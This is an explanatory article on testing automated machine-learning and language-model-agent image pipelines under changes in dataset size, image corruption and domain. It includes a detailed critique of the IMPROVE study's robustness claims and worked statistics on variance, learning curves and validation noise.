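# Robustness of automated machine learning pipelines to changes in dataset size, image quality and domain

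## How automated pipelines work and how data can change

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds predictive models with little human work. A user supplies a dataset, such as a folder of photographs sorted by what they show, and the software returns a classifier, which is a program that takes a new photograph and outputs a label. The process that turns the dataset into a classifier is called a pipeline, and it includes preparing the data, choosing a model, training it, and selecting which version to keep. A pipeline is automated when a search program or a team of language model agents makes these choices instead of a person.

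Developers usually test automated pipelines on images much like the training images. Users often work under less favorable conditions. They may have three hundred images instead of thirty thousand, a worse camera, or patients from a different country. Experiments are needed to show how well a pipeline and its classifier perform under those conditions, and understanding the experiments requires some knowledge of how a pipeline works and how datasets can differ.

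### From a folder of photographs to a classifier

Suppose a dermatology clinic has 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, each labelled with a biopsy result: 500 malignant and 9,500 benign. The pipeline first divides them into training, validation and test sets, and a common split would be 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe the standard roles of these sets in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. The pipeline uses the training set to fit the model's parameters, which in a neural network are millions of numerical weights. It uses the validation set during development to monitor progress and detect overfitting, where a model fits quirks of the training images that do not recur elsewhere. It uses the test set only after training, to estimate performance on unseen images. If the clinic photographed some patients several times, all the pictures of one patient belong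 in the same set, since otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of training images. Castro and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly return to the same test set let information leak into training, which makes the test scores less realistic.

The next step is augmentation, in which the pipeline makes altered copies of the training images, such as flipped, rotated, or slightly brighter or noisier versions. The copies keep their original labels, because a mirrored image of a melanoma still shows a melanoma. Augmentation enlarges a small dataset and exposes the model to variation it will meet in use, but only the kinds that someone chose to include. A pipeline that happens to blur its training images has an advantage when it is later tested on blurred images.

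The pipeline must also choose an architecture, the network's layout of layers and connections. With 8,000 images, few pipelines train a network from scratch. Most take one already trained on a large general collection, such as the more than one million everyday photographs in ImageNet, and continue training it on skin lesions, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has its own hyperparameters, which are values that a person or a program must choose before training begins. They include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how many images go into one update) and the number of passes over the data.

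Finally the pipeline compares the candidates that it has trained and keeps the one with the best validation score. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, write the whole business as one line,

m* = arg max h(m), with m in M,

where M is the set of programs that the pipeline could produce and h(m) is the score of program m on the validation set. The formula is worth a second look. If every validation photograph comes from one clinic's camera, nothing in h rewards a candidate that would also work with a different camera.

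How well a classifier appears to perform also depends on the score used. Accuracy is the share of images that get the correct label, and in this clinic a program that always outputs "benign" reaches 95%. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight. For each class, precision P is the share of images given that label that belong to the class, and recall R is the share of images in the class that were given the label. The F1 score for the class is 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average of these scores across classes. The always-benign program gets only about 0.49. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that output a number for how suspicious an image is, rather than only a label. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher number than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect.

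### What the software takes over

Classical AutoML searches through options that people define in advance. Hyperparameter search tries different settings, chosen at random, by Bayesian optimisation or by evolution. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial, while evolution mutates and recombines the best candidates. Architecture search tries different network layouts in the same ways. Ensembling combines the predictions of several trained models, which usually beats the best single one.

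Well-known systems combine these components in very different ways. In *AMLB*, Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) compared nine open-source frameworks on 104 tabular tasks. TPOT evolves whole pipelines from parts of the scikit-learn library. H2O AutoML alternates random search with ensembling. On tabular data, AutoGluon trains a preset list of models instead of searching, then trains a second layer on the data plus the first layer's predictions, and finally blends the second layer's outputs.

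Some automated tools work with images. *Auto-Keras* (2018) searches for an architecture by altering an existing network step by step, using Bayesian optimisation to choose the changes. AutoGluon's image tool instead starts from a pretrained model. *AutoGluon-Multimodal (AutoMM)* (2024) reports that, with three lines of code, the software can infer the type of problem, split off validation data, select a pretrained model and fine-tune it.

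Code-free commercial services run the same steps through a web page. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all sold versions in which a customer uploads labelled images and gets back a working classifier with performance scores. The search is mostly hidden, so an outside tester can do little more than change the input images and measure how the resulting classifier performs.

In an agent-built pipeline, one or more language model agents write and revise the code. Chen and colleagues write that an agent can introduce a new algorithm or rewrite the training procedure, whereas a classical system cannot readily search beyond the options its designers listed. Their system follows a loop that most such agents share. The agent starts from a working baseline and proposes a change, such as a different pretrained network. It writes the code on a separate branch, trains the model, and measures the gain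 in validation score. If the gain reaches a target the agent set beforehand, the change becomes part of the baseline. Otherwise, the agent rolls the code back. It keeps trying new changes until time runs out.

Pro² Agent adds two precautions. It changes one variable at a time where it can, so that any gain can be attributed to that change, and it keeps the validation labels on a grading service outside the agents' workspace, so the agents cannot train on them. IMPROVE, a team of agents for image classification, also refines its pipeline one component at a time. The designers of AIRA2, another agent of this kind, worked on making validation scores more consistent.

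*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler loop to turn raw data into predictions with minimal human help. Its nine agents work in four modules. The perception module identifies the contents of the files and the task. Semantic memory supplies current information about machine learning libraries, because a language model's built-in knowledge of them goes out of date. Episodic memory records earlier attempts and their errors, and the coding module writes, runs and repairs the program. The repairs stop once the code runs, with no further rounds to raise the score, so the quality of the classifier depends largely on the libraries that the code calls. Fang and colleagues tested the system on 21 competition tasks with images, text, tables or audio, and on 25 further datasets in raw form, where it reached a success rate of 0.92.

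The competition tasks come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on 75 past contests from the data science platform Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if it would have placed in the top 10% of human entrants in the largest contests, or the top 40% in the smallest. In 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the contests. In November 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% with 24 hours per task and 76.0% with 48 hours, from one run at each time limit.

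That is very fast progress at building models, but medals barely measure how well those models handle changed data. Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data where Kaggle had never released one, and checked that it resembled the original. The agents' developers have not measured robustness to such changes either. In *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 papers on agent-based AutoML and found that all of them report task performance and none evaluates robustness.

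Language models do not always search better than classical algorithms. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods for tuning a language model of about 50 million parameters, with three runs per method and 24 hours of GPU time per run. On a fixed list of 14 hyperparameters, the classical methods performed best. Two of the language model methods proposed settings that ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, even though they could see which earlier trials had failed. A language model agent that could rewrite the code came much closer, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it practically tied the best classical method. A hybrid of classical optimiser and language model beat both. The study covers one small task and uses models from early 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken, so it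 is weak evidence about today's agents, but it suggests that an evaluator should include a classical search in the comparison.

### How data can change

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. A source of data has a joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of image and label turns up there. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the training data and that of the data on which people use the model. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

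P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

P(x) is the mix of images and P(y) is the mix of labels. P(y | x) is the chance of each label given the image, and P(x | y) is the mix of images within one label. In each of the three textbook types of shift, one factor in P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y) changes while the other stays fixed.

| Type | What changes | What stays | Example from the skin clinic |
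|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A new lamp makes every photograph brighter |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | A cancer centre sends photographs, 40% of them malignant |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | A new laboratory classes some borderline growths as malignant |

Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, add conditional shift, in which P(x | y) changes because the same disease looks different in another population or on another device. Under concept shift, the rule that the model learned is no longer correct, and they regard this as the most severe type of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for it except recalibrating the labels or annotating images again.

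Label shift is milder, but it can change a classifier's scores even when the classifier and the appearance of each kind of lesion stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of malignant lesions and clears 95% of benign ones. At the clinic, where 5% of lesions are malignant, its accuracy is about 94% and its macro F1 about 0.78. At the cancer centre, where 40% are malignant, accuracy falls to 89% but macro F1 rises to about 0.88. AUC would not change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) identifies accuracy and F1 as among the most common metrics in medical image analysis and notes that both depend on class balance. A comparison between two hospitals therefore needs to account for class proportions before attributing a difference in scores to the model.

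Corruption means a degradation of the image, such as noise, blur or heavy compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged. Testers usually grade its severity from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). It fits best under covariate shift, where *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also places changes of brightness and contrast, but it fits less well as severity rises. Enough blur makes a melanoma and a harmless mole look the same, and the most likely label for the blurred image then depends on which sharp images produced it. Castro and colleagues' category of acquisition shift fits corruption better. They treat the image x as an imperfect measurement of some physical reality z and define acquisition shift as a change in P(x | z), so a corrupted image is a worse measurement of the same lesion.

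A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as a hospital, scanner, camera site or drawing style. A change of domain rarely involves only one type of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain tumour model trained on scans from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of older patients. A hospital then uses the model on scans from ordinary clinical scanners and a different age group. The image quality, the appearance of the brains and the proportions of tumour types all change at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow to describe common problems of moving a model between domains.

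A fall in accuracy at a new hospital can have several causes, and a tester cannot tell them apart from the accuracy figure alone. In a blur test the cause is known, but the change to the images is artificial. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method for distinguishing types of dataset shift, partly because a correction that works for a change of scanner can fail when the proportion of sick patients has changed.

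A training set can shrink without a shift in its distribution. A random sample of 500 of the clinic's 8,000 training photographs still comes from the same P(x, y), and Castro and colleagues list uniform subsampling as the only kind of selection that introduces no bias. The classifier will be worse because 500 examples determine its weights less precisely. But discarding the blurry photographs creates an acquisition shift, and keeping 250 of each class creates a label shift. A test of dataset size has to avoid both to isolate the effect of size.

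Pipelines trained on little data are still less robust to a shift. Nothing guarantees that a model will handle kinds of variation missing from its training images, and 500 photographs contain fewer skin tones, light sources and camera angles than 8,000. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in tissue images from several hospitals. Fine-tuning methods that often improved robustness to a new hospital with all 302,436 training images mostly failed to do so at one of two smaller sizes, about 3,000 or about 15,000. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that larger training sets were the only approach with broad benefits, but even a thousandfold increase came nowhere near closing the accuracy gap between original and shifted data.

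## Separating two questions: learning new data and surviving changed data

Suppose the skin clinic's pipeline has produced a good classifier, and a second clinic with a different camera wants one too. An evaluator could have the pipeline build a new classifier from some of the second clinic's labelled photographs, then test that classifier on others from the same clinic. Or the evaluator could test the original classifier, unchanged, on the second clinic's photographs.

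Retraining measures adaptability, the pipeline's ability to produce a good model for each new dataset. Testing the original classifier measures robustness, the model's ability to keep its accuracy on changed data without retraining. A pipeline can be highly adaptable without producing robust classifiers. For example, it might fit each clinic's lamp and camera so closely that every clinic gets an excellent classifier, but no classifier works at another clinic.

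### The two experiments

Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, define the goal of an adaptability test. They treat a learning algorithm A as a function that takes a dataset and returns a classifier, which is also a fair description of an automated pipeline. Its score is

Score(A) = average over tasks T of s_T(A(D_T)),

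where D_T is a training set of fixed size from task T, and s_T measures the resulting classifier on that task's test images. Nobody can average over every possible task, so their benchmark, VTAB, uses 19 of them, including pet breeds, satellite images, microscope slides and simple drawn shapes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start instead from a single classifier f that has finished training:

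Robustness(f) = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y),

where x is an ordinary test image, y is its label and c(x) is a corrupted copy. In an adaptability test, new data go into A and a new classifier comes out for every task. In a robustness test, A has already done its work and only the test images change.

The choice of experiment depends on how the pipeline will be used. Adaptability matters for a hospital group that can label a thousand images at each site and retrain there, while robustness matters for a company that ships one classifier to two hundred clinics. Testing adaptability takes more work, because it requires labelled training images from every new source and a full pipeline run on each. A robustness test needs only labelled test images, and artificially corrupted images keep their original labels.

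Developers of agent-built pipelines have mostly measured adaptability. Chopde, Pettiwala and colleagues (2025), in *PiML*, tested their agent on 26 varied contests from MLE-bench, each with its own training data. Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, found that a simple agent framework consistently wrote better adaptation code than human experts had, and that more complex agent designs did not always help. These results are encouraging for anyone who can retrain, but they give little guidance to someone who has to use a finished classifier on images from a failing camera.

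### Four combinations of training and test images

With corrupted images, an evaluator can choose clean or corrupted data for training, and again for testing.

| | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | Ordinary accuracy, the reference point | Robustness: how much accuracy survives damage that was absent from training |
| Corrupted training images | Side effects: how much accuracy on clean images the pipeline loses by training on bad ones | Adaptability: how well the pipeline learns from bad images when users will also supply bad images |

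The shift gap is the difference between the two cells in the top row, in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. Filling the table takes only two batches of pipeline runs, one on clean images and one on corrupted images, because every classifier can be evaluated on both test sets.

Training and testing on corrupted images measures adaptability only if the corruption is the same in both. Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier experiments in which networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, and fine-tuning on several blurs slightly lowered performance. So testing a classifier on blurred images after training it on noisy ones measures robustness, even though both sets of images are corrupted.

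For the same reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark and ask researchers to "clearly state" whether they did so. They allow ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions. Agent-built pipelines are awkward to classify under these rules because an agent may add blur or noise to the training images without being told to. The evaluator therefore has to read the agents' code to check whether an experiment planned as "clean training" still qualifies.

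### How IMPROVE builds a classifier

In *IMPROVE*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a team of language model agents on datasets of different sizes, on corrupted images and on several domains. They concluded that their system was robust to corrupted data and adapted well to new domains. Because the study covers all three kinds of change, it is a good example of how easily learning new data can be confused with surviving changed data.

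The user supplies a dataset and, optionally, a short description of the images. An agent called the Project Architect examines the dataset and drafts a complete pipeline, which the system divides among three specialists. The Data Engineer handles augmentation and other data processing, the Model Engineer handles the architecture, and the Training Engineer sets the hyperparameters and the optimisation algorithm. After each training run, a fifth agent, the Performance Analyst, reviews the logs and a summary of earlier attempts, picks one part to improve, and sends instructions to the engineer responsible. The system retrains the model and keeps the change only if performance improves.

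As in Pro² Agent, changing one part at a time shows what caused a gain. Xue and colleagues add some theoretical support for this strategy in a September 2025 revision of their paper. The results below come from an earlier version.

The prompts contain a good deal of human expertise. Xue and colleagues found that language models had information about strong techniques but rarely used them unless told to. The researchers so named some in the prompts, including ConvNeXt, a modern pretrained network, and MixUp and CutMix, two augmentation methods that combine training images.

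Each run had 20 iterations, but more than half usually crashed because of undefined variables, misused packages or mismatched array shapes. That left fewer than ten valid attempts, or about three for each part of the pipeline. Xue and colleagues ran the experiments three times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have since superseded. For the baseline, they prompted the same language model once for code to train a model with the right number of classes and ran the resulting script. This is a reasonable guess at what a non-expert would do, but the baseline therefore lacked both IMPROVE's expert hints and its repeated attempts.

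### What the scores show about adaptability

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of its test images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the dSprites task is to identify the orientation of a drawn shape. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

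| Dataset | IMPROVE, o1 | One prompt, o1 | IMPROVE, GPT-4o | One prompt, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.25 ± 0.18 | 79.40 ± 2.87 | 96.26 ± 3.11 | 92.90 ± 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 1 | 96.21 ± 0.26 | 76.54 ± 2.82 | 94.76 ± 1.58 | 54.25 ± 10.07 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 95.57 ± 1.28 | 76.62 ± 2.44 | 94.22 ± 0.38 | 62.18 ± 17.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 86.92 ± 2.12 | 46.30 ± 5.20 | 78.75 ± 1.69 | 48.15 ± 10.91 |
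| SVHN | 97.79 ± 0.15 | 95.13 ± 0.27 | 96.95 ± 0.46 | 92.50 ± 3.07 |
| dSprites orientation | 96.67 ± 0.05 | 59.97 ± 14.07 | 95.23 ± 0.74 | 65.15 ± 21.99 |

IMPROVE beat the single prompt in every case, by 3 to about 40 points. Its method of changing one part at a time explains only some of this gain. Xue and colleagues also built a version in which all the agents could revise their parts in every iteration. With o1, that version reached 95.79% on CIFAR-10 and 83.39% on TinyImageNet, about nine-tenths of IMPROVE's gain over the single prompt, so most of the gain with o1 must come from what the two versions share, such as the expert hints and the chance to try again. With GPT-4o, the two versions practically tied on CIFAR-10. IMPROVE led by 17 points on TinyImageNet, but the other version's three runs had a standard deviation of 19.

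The TinyImageNet scores may overstate how well both versions learn new data. Zhai and colleagues bar algorithms from pretraining on any of VTAB's tasks, even on unlabelled images, because an adaptability test should use data that are new to the algorithm. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, on which developers usually pretrain networks like ConvNeXt. If an agent picks such a network, the network has probably already learned the 200 classes, partly from larger copies of the same photographs.

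A different problem affects SVHN and dSprites, where Xue and colleagues compared IMPROVE with published results as well as with the single prompt. They had the Model Engineer use the vision transformer ViT-B/16 to match the network in the published experiments. In those experiments, ordinary fine-tuning reached 87.40% on SVHN and 46.70% on dSprites. Visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and a final layer while the rest of the network stays fixed, reached 78.10% and 47.90%. On dSprites, IMPROVE beat fine-tuning by 50 points, which would be extraordinary if the training data were the same.

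IMPROVE was almost certainly trained on more images than the methods in the published experiments, which accounts for most of the 50-point lead. Those experiments used the version of VTAB that allows 1,000 training images per task. *Visual Prompt Tuning for Generative Transfer Learning* (2022) gives the size of the full training sets as 65,931 images for SVHN and 589,824 for dSprites. Xue and colleagues do not state how many images IMPROVE had. They call the two datasets "smaller", which might mean the 1,000-image versions, but their scores make this unlikely. When Zhai and colleagues tried 18 algorithms with 1,000 images, the best scores were 89.6% on SVHN and 52.3% on dSprites orientation. With the full training sets, a network without pretraining reached 96.3% on both. The dSprites comparison is inexact because their task has 16 orientation classes and IMPROVE's has 40.

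The agents' design choices provide some of the best evidence of adaptation. A few initial dSprites pipelines mirrored the training images, which changes a shape's orientation and so makes its label wrong. The Performance Analyst flagged the problem. For house numbers, the agents randomly varied the brightness and colour of the training images to prepare the model for varied lighting. This might well make the classifier more robust, but Xue and colleagues did not test it under lighting that differed from the training data.

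### Did IMPROVE pass a robustness test?

The robustness claim is based on CIFAR-10-C, and whether it holds depends on which row of the two-by-two table the experiment belongs to. Xue and colleagues do not state whether the agents trained on clean or corrupted images.

There are two reasons to think that the training images were corrupted. First, CIFAR-10-C comes without a training set, and Xue and colleagues write that they divided unsplit datasets into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they did so here, both the training and test images were corrupted. Second, the scripts from o1's single prompt had nearly identical accuracy at severity 1 and severity 5. A classifier trained only on clean images would normally do worse as the corruption became more severe, while one trained afresh at each severity could learn to compensate.

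This is an inference, and Xue and colleagues may instead have trained on the standard clean images and used CIFAR-10-C only for testing. But if the inference is right, the experiment measured adaptability to corrupted data, and the claim of robustness has no support. The drop in performance from clean to corrupted images would also be hard to interpret. If each test photograph appeared once in the corrupted set, the agents had about 8,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000, so some of the drop could come from having less data.

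Xue and colleagues also don't say which images IMPROVE used to decide whether to keep a change. They describe training and test sets but no validation set. If IMPROVE used the test images, it could keep whichever attempt happened to score best on them, whereas the single prompt had only one attempt. On 2,000 test images, choosing the best of ten equally good models with 95% accuracy would add about 0.75 points on average, and less if the models made similar mistakes. That is too little to explain a 19-point lead over the baseline, but more than the 0.64-point difference between IMPROVE's scores at severities 1 and 5.

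Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the agents did train on clean images. The scores would then measure robustness, but the verdict would still depend on the arithmetic. With o1, going from clean images to severity 5 gives these results:

| | Clean accuracy | Severity 5 accuracy | Points lost | Clean error | Severity 5 error | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPROVE | 98.25% | 95.57% | 2.68 | 1.75% | 4.43% | 2.5 |
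| One prompt | 79.40% | 76.62% | 2.78 | 20.60% | 23.38% | 1.1 |

IMPROVE and the single prompt are equally robust when measured by accuracy points lost, since corruption adds about 27 mistakes per thousand images to each. The single prompt looks much better when measured by proportional growth in error, because IMPROVE goes from one mistake in 57 images to one in 23, while the single prompt's error rate grows only slightly relative to where it started. But this ratio favours bad classifiers, and a program that guesses at random would look perfectly robust because corruption cannot raise its error rate.

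Hendrycks and Dietterich deal with this by reporting two measures, one based on total errors on corrupted images and one based only on the errors that corruption adds. More simply, an evaluator can report clean and corrupted accuracy side by side. Of these two systems, IMPROVE is the better choice for damaged images because it makes less than a fifth as many mistakes on them.

### Why one run is not enough

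The scripts GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt averaged 54.25% on mildly corrupted images and, surprisingly, 62.18% on badly corrupted ones. The standard deviations were 10 and 17 points, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that corruption helps.

Results vary a little between ordinary training runs because the network starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. When a language model writes the training program, the program can vary too. GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt may differ in which network they use, whether it starts from pretrained weights or from scratch, and how many passes it trains for. With spreads of 10 and 17 points at the two severities, the difference between one run at each has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Averaging three runs at each severity reduces this to about 12, which is still more than the 8-point difference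 that Xue and colleagues observed. With about 25 runs at each severity, it would fall to 4 points, and an 8-point difference would begin to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation.

Results from GPT-4o's single prompt varied even more on some other datasets, with standard deviations of 22 points on dSprites and 33 on a set of handwritten Arabic letters. For the letters, Xue and colleagues report a mean of 59% over three runs. Two runs near 78% and one near 22% would produce that mean and spread, and none of the three classifiers would then score close to the mean. A user normally runs a pipeline once and gets one classifier, so an evaluator should report the worst run as well as the mean.

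IMPROVE reduced this variation considerably, with a smaller standard deviation than the single prompt in 19 of 20 comparisons (ten datasets, each with two language models). The exception was TinyImageNet with the smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, where IMPROVE's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, against 7 for the single prompt. IMPROVE has an obvious advantage here because it can discard failed attempts, and the reduced variation may be the study's most useful finding for non-experts. Xue and colleagues also write that changing all the parts at once made results much more variable, but this holds in only two of their four comparisons. Three runs are too few to settle such questions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value.

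This problem affects robustness tests less, because the evaluator can test each classifier on clean and corrupted copies of the same images and calculate the drop in score within each run. For example, three runs might score 90%, 75% and 60% on clean images and 85%, 70% and 55% on corrupted ones. The runs differ widely in quality, but each loses 5 points. In an adaptability test, each dataset gets its own classifier, so scores can't be paired this way and more runs are needed to detect a difference of the same size.

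### Why four contests cannot isolate size, quality or domain

Xue and colleagues also entered IMPROVE in four Kaggle contests, which they chose because each used accuracy as its main score and had a public leaderboard. The datasets range from 3,529 to 53,199 images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with IMPROVE's leaderboard rank in brackets.

| Contest | Images | Classes | IMPROVE, o1 | One prompt, o1 | IMPROVE, GPT-4o | One prompt, GPT-4o | Best entry |
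|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four animals | 3,529 | 4 | 99.82 (1 of 221) | 95.06 | 95.18 (184 of 221) | 91.96 | 99.91 |
| Kitchenware | 9,367 | 6 | 97.63 (31 of 115) | 90.44 | 97.93 (25 of 115) | 85.81 | 99.58 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 21,367 | 5 | 89.31 (1,591 of 3,900) | 80.93 | 85.74 (2,892 of 3,900) | 77.48 | 91.52 |
| Arabic letters | 53,199 | 65 | 95.10 (6 of 177) | 91.62 | 84.03 (85 of 177) | 59.46 | 96.80 |

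The first-place rank in the animal contest is puzzling, because 99.82% is below the best listed score of 99.91%. Perhaps one of the three runs scored higher than their average. All four contests are public, so GPT-4o and o1 may have learned from solutions that human entrants posted online.

IMPROVE with o1 scores highest on the animal dataset, which has the fewest images, because telling a cat from a horse is easier than telling one leaf disease from another. The best human entries follow the same order, with the highest scores on the animals and the lowest on the cassava leaves. The differences in score therefore shouldn't be attributed to dataset size. Total image counts are also misleading, because the Arabic dataset is 15 times as large as the animal dataset but has 65 classes, so both have between 800 and 900 images per class.

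The contests differ in image quality and domain, but also in other ways, so the effects are hard to separate. Most of the cassava photographs came from inexpensive cameras in Uganda, and cassava has the lowest accuracy, but it is also the only contest about plant disease. Subtracting IMPROVE's score from the best human score removes some of the difference in difficulty. With o1, the shortfall is 0.09 points for the animals, 1.95 for kitchenware, 2.21 for cassava and 1.70 for Arabic letters, with no steady trend with dataset size. IMPROVE came sixth on the largest dataset with o1 and 184th out of 221 on the smallest with GPT-4o, although Xue and colleagues write that it ranks particularly well on smaller and less complex datasets.

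More contests of this kind would not help much, because each would bring a new task. To measure the effect of dataset size, an evaluator has to keep the task the same, for instance by giving the pipeline 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 of the cassava photographs and testing every classifier on the same held-out photographs. The Arabic letters would suit a test of domain, since they come from 82 writers. The evaluator could run the pipeline on letters from 70 writers and test the resulting classifier on letters from the other 12.

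## Testing with less or dirtier training data

A size test on the cassava photographs changes only the number of training images. An evaluator can also keep the number of examples fixed and make the data dirtier by adding noise to images, changing some labels or leaving errors in a table. The pipeline trains again on each version of the data, so both kinds of test mainly measure adaptability.

### How to run a size test

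The evaluator first sets aside a fixed test set, say 5,000 of the 21,367 photographs. The evaluator then draws 16,000 of the remaining photographs at random, then 4,000 of those 16,000, then 1,000 of those 4,000. Because the subsets are nested, each larger subset only adds photographs to the smaller one, so a lucky draw affects the comparison less. Every subset should keep the class proportions of the full dataset.

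The evaluator then runs the whole pipeline from the beginning on each subset. Letting the pipeline choose a network using all 16,000 photographs and then retraining that network on 1,000 would take less computation, but the choice would depend on labels that a user with 1,000 photographs does not have. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), deep networks follow a regular curve only if someone retunes the hyperparameters and model size for each sample size, which is another reason to rerun the whole pipeline.

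Routine preprocessing such as rescaling can leak information when it is fitted on data outside the training subset. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, built a database of learning curves for tabular data in two versions, one of which avoids this leak by fitting the preprocessing on the training subset alone. They consider the leak acceptable for choosing a model faster, but not for estimating how much data a user needs.

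Testers also have to choose whether to limit the search by time or by number of candidates. A time limit is closer to real use, but in 24 hours a pipeline can try far more candidates on 1,000 photographs than on 16,000. Fixing the number of candidates better isolates the effect of data size.

Finally, the evaluator repeats everything with new random draws and plots each run's error and the mean error against training size. Yan and colleagues use 25 combinations of splits. Running that many would be expensive with a team of agents, but even five would reveal a pipeline that occasionally fails.

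### Fitting a learning curve

The mean error often follows a power law,

error(n) = a n^(-b) + c,

where n is the number of training examples, a sets the scale, b is how quickly the error falls, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012) describes the standard recipe of drawing repeated subsets, averaging their errors and fitting this formula. Some researchers leave out c and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, but *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) points out that this works only if the final error is zero.

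Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 26% with 1,000 photographs, 18% with 4,000 and 14% with 16,000. The first fourfold increase removes 8 percentage points and the second removes 4. Under the power law, each fourfold increase shrinks the gain by the factor 4^(-b), so 4^(-b) = 4/8 and b = 0.5. Later increases would remove 2 points, then 1, and so on, for a total of 4, so the floor c is 10%. The error at 1,000 photographs then gives a = (0.26 − 0.10) × √1,000, or about 5.06. The curve predicts an error of 12% with 64,000 photographs.

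If the last measurement had been 15% instead of 14%, the same calculation would give b = 0.71 and a floor of 13.2%. Two runs of the same pipeline could easily differ by one point, yet that difference moves the estimated floor by more than three points. An evaluator therefore needs more than three dataset sizes and should treat forecasts far beyond the largest one as rough.

The learning-curve exponent varies between tasks. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) fitted b = 0.62 to a network trained on 900 to 9,000 plant photographs, and cites 0.35 for ImageNet. Doubling the data would cut the reducible error by about 35% for the plants and 22% for ImageNet. The plant photographs had a plain background and less variation within each class, which probably made them easier to learn. *Learning curves in natural and artificial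 systems* (2026) explains that exponents tend to be small in high-dimensional problems, so doubling the sample reduces the error only slightly.

Some curves do not fit the formula. Yan and colleagues found significant misbehaviour in about 14% of their curves, including errors that rose with more data and sudden improvements after a long plateau. The rate was 28% for a simple neural network and 2% for gradient boosting, a method that adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes. An automated pipeline may switch algorithms as the data grow, which could add more jumps.

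Which method is best can also depend on the size of the dataset. In *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (2025), a classifier with k = 5 labelled examples scored 69.4% using images alone and 85.6% using images plus metadata. The two were nearly level at k = 20, and with more examples the image-only classifier scored higher, 92.2% to 89.4%.

### Noisy choices from small validation sets

A pipeline that keeps a tenth of 1,000 photographs for validation has only 100 for comparing candidate models. The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of validation images. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points with 100 images and 0.4 with 5,000.

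Suppose the pipeline must choose between two models with true accuracies of 90% and 92%. If their mistakes are independent, it will pick the worse one about 30% of the time with 100 validation images, and about once in 4,000 times with 5,000 images. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the comparison less noisy. But a search usually compares many more than two models, so the best one is harder to identify.

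In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) counted how often, in 14,400 searches on tabular data, a search replaced a setting with one that scored better in validation but did worse on unseen data. The odds of ending up with such a setting were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500.

A small dataset therefore harms both the pipeline's training and its choices. To separate the effects, the evaluator can rerun the pipeline on 1,000 cassava photographs but validate on 5,000 others that are in neither that subset nor the test set. If the test error falls substantially, much of the original problem came from poor choices.

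### Size tests of automated tools

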